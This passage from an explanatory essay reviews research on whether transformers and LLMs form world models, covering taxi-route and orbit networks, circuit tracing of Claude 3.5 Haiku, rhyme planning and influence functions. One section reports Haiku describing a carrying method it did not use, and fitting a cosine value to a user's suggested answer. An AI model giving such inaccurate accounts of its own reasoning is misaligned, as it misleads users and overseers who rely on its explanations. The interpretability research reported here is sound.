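The random-walk model still failed half the compression tests, a score of 0.50. It passed them all when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move, so the inconsistencies appear only beyond that move. The score also depends heavily on the threshold, which is the probability the model must give a move for it to count as accepted. In a smaller set of tests, the model scored 0.16 on compression with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.79 with 0.01%. At 0.01%, its distinction scores were still 1.00 and 0.97. With a threshold of one in a million, compression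 reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. No threshold gave perfect scores, as Vafa and colleagues stress, but the 0.50 does not measure how much of the map the model has. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test for such models that needs no threshold.

The study's best-known result is a map of the streets that would have to exist for the model's routes to be possible. Vafa and colleagues asked the random-walk model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew the map from its answers. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a street only when a route required one. The resulting map is a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that run east and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes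 was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, September 2026). For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the network's activity to tell, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. It did at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

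They also tested the streets. They added the code for one intersection to the network's activity, fed in a move, and recorded which intersection's code grew most. That intersection was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. This comes close to a transition model, which is what LeCun means by "world model".

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model produces impossible streets because it loses track of where it is. The codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activity. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can activate the code for another intersection, and the model makes a move that is legal there but not at its true position. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

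The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet this description, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to draw the tangled map. Repeated detours also put the taxi in this situation.

The compression test has a related problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the network encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still almost always encoded the correct position. So a low score can reflect the difficulty of the rest of the journey.

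This largely refutes the conclusion that the random-walk model is far from having recovered the street map. The model is still not coherent in the strict sense, because its predictions depend on how the taxi got to a corner. The evidence also doesn't show that the model plans. The network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an encoding of the direction to the destination. When they fixed the compass to north, the taxi went north, and when they removed it, the taxi made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations. The model can follow a compass without comparing the results of different routes, and training on random walks does little to encourage such comparisons.

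People's mental maps are inconsistent too. In a standard example from psychology, people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, though it lies to the west. It would be odd to conclude that they have no model of the United States. Comparing the network with a driver is unfair in one respect, because a driver can see street signs and the network has only its list of moves. A person who had to count 60 turns blindfolded would probably get lost too. But most people who take a wrong turn realize they may be lost and slow down or ask for help, while these models continue with directions that no car could follow.

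The models' small size, another common objection, can't explain much here, because the larger ones have about 150,000 parameters for every street segment in Manhattan. Their training on only one task matters more, since training on many tasks that use the same map would put more pressure on a model to keep it consistent.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

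$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples and tides. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that Newton's contribution was ideas "that were able to generalize to new tasks".

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the Newtonian laws that explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. It predicted positions in new systems extremely well. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

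To find out what the network had learned, they used an *inductive-bias probe*. Unlike the probes in the Othello work, it does not read the network's activity. It trains the network a little further on a small new task and examines how the network generalizes. For a simple case, imagine painting each floor of the four-floor building red or blue at random. We show the lift network a few lists of button presses with the colour of the floor where each one ends, then ask for the colours after other lists. If the network organizes its inputs by floor, two lists that end on the same floor should get the same colour, whichever colours we chose. Lists that end on different floors should often get different ones. Repeating this with many random paintings gives two scores:

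$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat y_i = \hat y_j \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = P(\hat y_i \neq \hat y_j \mid \text{different states}),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the network's answer for input $i$. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 0 means chance and 1 is perfect. On a line of five positions, much like a lift shaft, a transformer whose top choice of move was always legal scored only 0.48 and 0.68.

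For the orbits, the researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

Then they trained it to predict the force itself. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, its predictions were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was

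$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which does not depend on distance at all. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses and positions, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true values of the force from every test system, which is enough to fix the effect of the masses. The network needed these values because a planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its path. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the search returned another wrong formula, $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$. I put less weight on the variety of the formulas, since a formula search applied to inaccurate predictions can return something different each time, and the control shows only that the search is stable when the predictions are good.

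In the same study, a transformer trained on Othello games clearly carried over something it had learned about the board to a new task. When the task was to say which player had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. This result counts against the conclusion Vafa and colleagues drew from applying their probe to Othello networks, that they don't use the board when they learn new tasks.

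### The same tests on general-purpose LLMs

Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force task to three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet, with an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to predict the other outcomes. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but not that the outcomes were forces. A model that applied the inverse-square law would need only one known outcome, which it could multiply by the squared distance at that position and then divide by the squared distance at each new position.

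Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong, though simpler than those from the orbit network. All three models can surely state Newton's law, so they failed to apply a law that appears many times in their training data. This fits LeCun's remark that an LLM can fail on a basic notion when a question comes in an unfamiliar form. But the experiment was small and used old models, and writing out 450 numbers one by one tests whether a model can sustain a long task as well as whether it can apply physics.

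The 2024 study tested LLMs on coherence more directly, with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole plan. Compression measures whether a model judges further clues the same way after two sets of clues that allow the same plans. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on this measure, and the best of the eight LLMs, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53.

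These scores exaggerate the problem, because a model failed a case if it was inconsistent on any one of five further clues. A model that judged each clue correctly 84% of the time, with random errors, would score about 0.21. GPT-4 could therefore have a sound model of the puzzle but often make mistakes in applying it, rather than have no model at all. The difference may not matter much to a user who needs reliable answers.

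### Finding the right representation

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun also uses the planets as an example. Seen from Earth, some planets at times seem to move backwards, and rules for this are hard to find. The reason becomes obvious once you picture Earth and the other planets circling the sun: Earth sometimes overtakes them. LeCun concludes that much of science is choosing a good representation, one that leaves out what can't be predicted.

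The orbit network had this advantage from the start, since its data gave positions around a sun, but it still missed the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to a different representation, the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The network starts with unrelated random codes for the tokens, so the codes for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear function could recover the true coordinates from the codes with a fit of $R^2 = 0.86$, where 1 is perfect. This lost most of the fine detail, and a network can't compute $1/r^2$ without accurate distances.

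They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up with each step until the planet fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the training data to make the network correct its errors. The transformer then predicted orbits better than the versions that used tokens.

The physics the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

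The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \frac{\mathbf{F}_t}{m}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $m$ its mass. A network that sees only $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ has to compute the force term, because everything else in the formula is simple addition. The method also relies on every sun in the data having the same mass. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, but you need a third to see how strongly the sun is pulling. So the experiment shows that a transformer can represent gravity, but the researchers did much of the work of pointing it there.

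The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction may therefore favour fitting an ellipse over calculating the force. The force matters more for LeCun's purposes, because if a rocket pushed the planet, Newton's law would give the new path immediately, while fitting a curve would first require several positions on the new orbit.

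This evidence supports LeCun's complaint about turning the physical world into tokens. It doesn't support replacing transformers, since Liu and colleagues repaired one by changing its input and training. Their network also predicts exact coordinates, whereas LeCun wants predictions in an abstract representation.

Other researchers have moved closer to LeCun's proposal while keeping the language model. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to summarize the past in one consistent state. They train it to predict the next token and also to predict its own next internal state from the current state and the next token. This is LeCun's "state, action, next state" with a token as the action. They prove that if training fully succeeds at both predictions,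 the internal state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. They also report better results than ordinary training on tests of world modelling and planning.

A simpler change is to have the model predict several tokens ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that this makes the model's internal states for the same place and destination more alike, but can also make it learn streets that don't exist. Suppose the training routes are A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict E two steps ahead also strengthens the link from A to D, which no route contains. To prevent this, they also train the model to match its predictions to the internal states it reaches along a route. On small street networks, the similarity between states for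 the same place and destination rose from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.32 with four-token prediction and 0.38 with the correction. They report that the method also makes models more robust on the Manhattan taxi data.

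## Inside deployed language models: lookup or computation

The Othello and taxi networks each learned one small world from millions of examples of it. A general-purpose LLM learns from text about almost everything, and that text contains answers to much of what people ask. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correct answer whether the model recalled it or worked it out, and have to follow the steps inside the network. The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, arrives at particular words.

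### How tracing works

Each layer of an LLM has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the neuron blocks. Its units, called *features*, are inactive most of the time, and many respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at each token.

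The researchers then run a prompt through this substitute and measure how much each feature contributes to the later ones. The input to a feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Feature $t$ becomes active if $h_t$ passes a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program discards about nine tenths of the features, which typically costs only 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers label the rest by hand and group those that do the same job.

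The resulting diagram describes the substitute, which may not work the same way as Claude. Ameisen and colleagues compared a small 18-layer test model with its substitutes, using words that the test model predicted correctly but without much confidence. The best substitute predicted the same next word only 50% of the time. For each prompt they study, they add a correction that makes the two outputs match exactly, but the substitute could still reach that output by different steps. They therefore treat the diagram as a hypothesis and test it on the real model, usually by reversing the activity of a group of features and checking whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

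The method also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, only what information it moved. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. These examples can therefore show that Haiku contains a certain mechanism, but not how often Haiku uses it.

Other groups have since used the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, reproduced many of the findings on small open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes how an LLM can do the labelling.

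### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The Texas features then combine with features for naming a capital to promote the word "Austin". If Haiku were recalling a similar sentence from its training data, it wouldn't need to represent Texas internally.

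The results of the interventions mostly matched the trace. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

To replace the middle step, they first ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so a stored sentence about Dallas can't explain the answer. Haiku must look up the capital of whichever state its internal activity represents. Swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

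The trace also contains a shortcut, a set of direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model from Google. A model can therefore look up an association and reason in two steps at once on the same question.

Two-step recall is also unreliable. In earlier research that Lindsey and colleagues summarize, models did not always use the middle step, and some errors arose because they reached it too late. If a network computes "Texas" only in one of its last layers but looks up capitals in an earlier one, it can't combine the two facts even though it stores both. The number of layers is the limit, as with Othello-GPT, and a reasoning model can get past it by writing down "Texas" first.

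This example is only modest evidence against LeCun's retrieval claim. Both steps recall a stored fact, so LeCun could fairly describe them as two retrievals in a row. The example does refute the cruder idea that an LLM finds the stored text most like the question and copies what comes next.

A further experiment shows more flexible recombination. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that much of the computation used the same features in all three languages. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they instead replaced "small" with "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", also in the right language. The operation, the word and the language thus behave like separate parts that the model can combine freely,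 which would be odd if it stored each phrase whole. However, the synonym swap only began to work when the synonym features were set to about four times their normal activity, and the researchers used six times. According to Anthropic, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does.

### 36 + 59

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so an LLM could have memorized them all. If Haiku had stored "36 + 59 = 95" as a single fact, disrupting that fact should make it lose the answer altogether. The trace instead shows two calculations running side by side:

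```
  about 36 --+
             +--> "about 36 + about 60" --> about 92 --+
  about 59 --+                                         |

+--> 95
  ends in 6 -+                                         |
             +--> "6 + 9" ------------> ends in 5 -----+
  ends in 9 -+
```

The upper path estimates the sum at about 92, and the lower path finds that its last digit is 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

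Ameisen and colleagues disrupted each path separately. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the path for the last digit failed but the estimate mostly survived. Haiku answered 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern, since 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes disrupted the estimate and left the last digit alone. Suppressing the "6 + 9" features spread the answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the estimate remained.

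The "6 + 9" step is itself a lookup. Haiku has memorized the sums of single digits, as most people have, and there is a mathematical reason why it needs a step of this kind. Suppose a feature received its input directly from the two numbers. By the formula above, its input would be one amount $u(a)$ that depends on the first number plus another amount $v(b)$ that depends on the second. It follows that

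$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so at least one term on the right must also pass the threshold. A feature meant to detect "the sum is 5" would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network has to recognize particular pairs of digits before combining the results.

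The table may partly be a product of the tracing method. Other researchers found evidence that LLMs arrange numbers along a helix, a kind of spiral, and add them by trigonometry, which would still be calculation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that tracing can split a smooth structure like this into many separate features, which then look like table entries. They also note that a trace shows how the model computes a single sum, not how it adds in general.

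LeCun now exempts mathematics from his retrieval claim, so a model's ability to compute a bare sum is weak evidence against his present view. But the same "6 + 9" feature is also active in ordinary text that doesn't state a sum, where the model has to recognize that one is needed. In one case, Haiku was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year became 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Haiku had to add a typical duration of 38 or 39 minutes to a starting time to predict when a measurement ended.

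Retrieval is a better account of how Haiku explains its addition. When asked how it got 95, Haiku said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace shows nothing like it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

On harder problems, Haiku may neither look up the answer nor compute it. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, the trace showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one. In a variant, the user claimed to have already worked out that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the step was easy, such as the square root of 64, it calculated 8 whatever answer the user suggested. So the 36 + 59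 example does not show that Haiku computes whenever it writes out a computation.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The third example concerns planning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that only retrieved could repeat a couplet from its training data. A model that only predicted a likely next word could improvise, writing most of the line without taking the rhyme into account and then picking a rhyming word at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

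They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. The "rabbit" features also acted through features for comparisons to promote the word "like", several words before the rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku restructured the line to end naturally in "habit".

The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the next line ended with that word. After a first line ending in "light", for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", but the rest of the line leads up to it. In the carrot poem, the researchers tried a similar change at every token, and it worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because Haiku doesn't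 always plan or because the substitute lacks the right features.

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment and have turned to open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to write a certain word later, and also to write the words that prepare for it. Predicting a later word with a probe is not enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

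Their simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and did worse when the researchers suppressed its features for the planned noun. Not knowing the answer doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors, because in a similar test with subtraction, some could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog". On couplets, even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead.

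In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters plan their rhymes. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they computed the average difference in a model's activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other. They then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. The second line usually took the new rhyme, except in models that rhymed badly anyway, and its earlier words changed as well. They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line does prepare for the rhyme. They conclude that planning is universal in such models, starting from 1 billion parameters.

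But in most of the models, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with. Making the model treat "brick" as "pain" changes the rhyme it needs, and the model could look back at the altered word when choosing a rhyme, without planning ahead. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, because the model has finished reading the first line and has not started the second. The table compares the results of intervening there. In the open models, researchers copied in the activity from a poem with a different rhyme.

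| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Added features for a chosen word | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Copied activity, best single layer | 63% |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | Copied activity, each layer in turn | Almost none |
| Open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | Copied activity, all layers | 11 of 1,260, against 4 with no change |

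Ma and Rui (2026) report the results for the three large open models in *Where's the Plan?*. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, but only Gemma used that information. The other two kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line, which shows that a probe can find information a network represents but doesn't use. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention units that copy information from the rhyme word to the line break.

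The last row comes from Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026). Jacopin also added features for a rhyme word at the line break, much as Anthropic had done. The word then appeared at the start of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. The added features seem to have made the small models write the word next rather than plan a line ending in it. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Haiku result, because the models are far smaller and the tools for finding features differed. The result also fits *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which reports that Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no evidence of planning.

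Some LLMs choose a rhyme before they start the line, but many do not. Within a model family, larger models seem more likely to do this, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed no such plan and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did.

The Haiku result is a small but real counterexample to LeCun's claim that language models are "completely incapable" of planning. The model represents the rhyme word in advance, and when researchers change that word, the model chooses different words to lead up to the new one. But the rhyme word is part of the model's own output, so Haiku doesn't need to predict how anything outside the text will respond. The experiment also doesn't show that Haiku imagines one line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit" and picks the better one. It may just activate both words and write toward the one with the stronger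 activation.

### Places, dates and directions

The traced examples provide little evidence about whether LLMs represent the physical world. In an early test of this in 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the Llama 2 models. The probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place, or the date of a historical figure or a work of art, from a model's activity as it read the name. The models had learned this from text alone. But the location of Paris is a fixed fact that many texts mention or imply, and storing such facts as a map is still storing them. The result is evidence that the models organize their knowledge, but not that they keep track of a changing situation.

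Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied spatial arrangements described only in the prompt. They gave Llama 3.2 3B short descriptions built from 61 objects and six relations, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly.

The researchers then tested whether the model's internal directions combine like directions in real space. "Below" should be the reverse of "above", and "above and to the right" should be the sum of "above" and "right". Both were nearly true in a three-dimensional summary of the activity. There, in one of the later layers, "above" plus "right" and similar sums in the plane differed from the model's direction for the combination by an average of 6 degrees. In the full activity, they differed by 67 degrees, and "in front" and "behind"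 were closer to perpendicular than to opposite. The spatial geometry therefore describes a small part of what the model represents, and the researchers had selected that part because it captures the differences between relations.

To test whether the model uses this part, they added one of the directions to its activity just before it answered, then asked where an object was. They ran 100 trials for each relation:

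| Direction added | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |
| All six | 74.3% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than the Othello edits. The researchers counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the right word, so an internal direction that only made the model more likely to write "above" would also score 100%. In Othello, the edit changed one disc, and the network had to compute which moves became legal as a result. A comparable test would move the cup below the table and ask where the book is relative to the table, which depends on the cup's position.

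Even a successful test of that kind would show only that the model represents a state. Tehenan and colleagues say they did not study movement or whether the model keeps track of objects that go out of sight. A world model of the kind LeCun means would also have to predict where the cup ends up if someone pulls the table away.

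## Tracing answers back to training documents

Circuit tracing shows how a model produces an answer, but not which training documents it learned the answer from. If an LLM answers by recalling stored text, each answer should depend mainly on the few training documents that contain it. Researchers could test this by deleting one document, retraining the model and checking whether its answer changes, but this usually takes far too much computation (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). They therefore estimate the change with an *influence function*, a tool from statistics.

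### Estimating the effect of one document

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average penalty $L$ over $N$ documents. Suppose we give one document, $x_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(x_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, L(x_m, \theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the document. The influence of $x_m$ on an answer is the rate at which the answer's log-probability $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ moves away from zero:

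$$I_f(x_m) = -\nabla f^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_m).$$

Here $\nabla L(x_m)$ gives the direction in which the document moves the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalty, describes how much the whole training set limits that movement. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts the resulting movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that more weight on the document would have made the answer more probable.

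In a very small case, a model with one parameter learns the average of 100 numbers. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 30. Without the 30, the average would be $970/99 \approx 9.798$. The influence function gives an estimate of $10 - 20/100 = 9.8$. In an LLM, $H$ has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Forty facts and forty calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the full training data for one question would take about as much computation as the original training, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions.

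Forty of the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other forty needed a short calculation. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. They found the answers to only two of the smaller model's calculation questions (which they report as 7.4%, though two out of 40 is 5%) and none of the larger model's. Even for those two, the answers to the separate steps came from different documents.

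The factual answers look like retrieval. For the question about the tallest mountain, the most influential document was a trivia list with nearly the same question and its answer. A Portuguese news report about a climber on Everest also contained the answer. For the slope questions, the influential documents tended to explain the method instead. One was a short JavaScript program that computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, and another was an exam question about the same formula. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

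The same documents also tended to influence answers to different slope questions. In the smaller model, the influence scores for two slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions. The shared topic can't explain much of this similarity, because the average correlation was 0.05 between the slope questions and a control question in which the slope was given and the model just had to repeat it.

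The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample contained few answers to slope questions. The sums provide a better test. For 13 of the 20, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but did not reach the top 500. For example, a post about a number puzzle contained "4+5=9" but ranked 2,140th for (5 + 4) × 2. That is in the top 0.05% of 5 million documents, so stored sums may contribute somewhat to the model's answers.

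The equations don't fit the pattern well. In the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions had a higher correlation than any pair of a slope question with another kind of question. The equivalent was true of only 34 of the 190 pairs of equations, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation between equations.

Computer code was unusually common among the influential documents for calculations. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, were 50 to 62 times as common in the top 50 documents as in the training data. But code was also common among the documents that made the right answers less probable, and among those that influenced the control questions, which needed no reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) argues that the benefit comes from text with clearly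 structured reasoning steps rather than from code as such.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments in which training models on abstract procedural data improved their later training on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The procedural data contain no facts about the world, so the models can't have gained a store of answers from them.

### One slope, two explanations

One question asked for the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19). The larger model wrote out the formula and then

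$$\frac{19 - 62}{95 - 94} = \frac{-43}{1} = -43.$$

The model might have stored this answer, or it might have stored the procedure and applied it to these numbers. The two explanations predict different things:

| | Stored answer | Stored procedure |
|---|---|---|
| If 19 becomes 20 | Still −43, or the answer to some other question | −42 |
| Influential documents | Different ones for each question | The same ones for every slope question |
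| Typical mistake | The answer to a similar question | A slip in the method, such as −1/43 from swapping x and y |
| To cover all whole coordinates from 0 to 99 | About 100 million answers | One formula and some arithmetic |

The influence scores mostly support the stored-procedure explanation. Another question used the points (90, 20) and (94, 64), which give a slope of 11. The two answers differ, but the documents' influence on them had a correlation of 0.89. In the smaller model, the correlation was only 0.55 for two questions that both had the answer −22, apparently because one of the written solutions had fewer line breaks.

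That last detail also shows a weakness in the scores. They cover the whole written solution, most of which is wording that hardly changes from one question to the next. The top documents may therefore reveal more about where the model learned to set out a slope calculation than about how it calculates 19 − 62. The circuits for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence that a model can do such arithmetic.

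The smaller model's solutions also suggest that it doesn't always follow a clean procedure. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), it correctly reached a ratio of −1. It then added a step to multiply the ratio by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which should have given 1, but it still wrote −1. The extra step looks like a fragment of another method that the model retrieved but didn't carry out.

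Using a stored procedure is therefore more than retrieval. The model retrieves the formula, but it must also select the right formula for the question, put four numbers in the right places and do the arithmetic. The result can be a number that appears in no document.

*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) separates recalling a method from applying it. The researchers built an external library of procedures taken from earlier solutions and let reasoning models look them up while working on new problems. The models did better in mathematics, science and coding, so they could evidently apply methods that they had not recalled, or not recalled well enough, by themselves.

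This evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of LeCun's claim. A model can apply a stored procedure to new numbers, but that procedure may not help with a problem for which nobody has written down a method. Ruis and colleagues found shared influence only between questions of the same type, so their study doesn't show that models can combine methods or invent them.

### How reliable the estimates are

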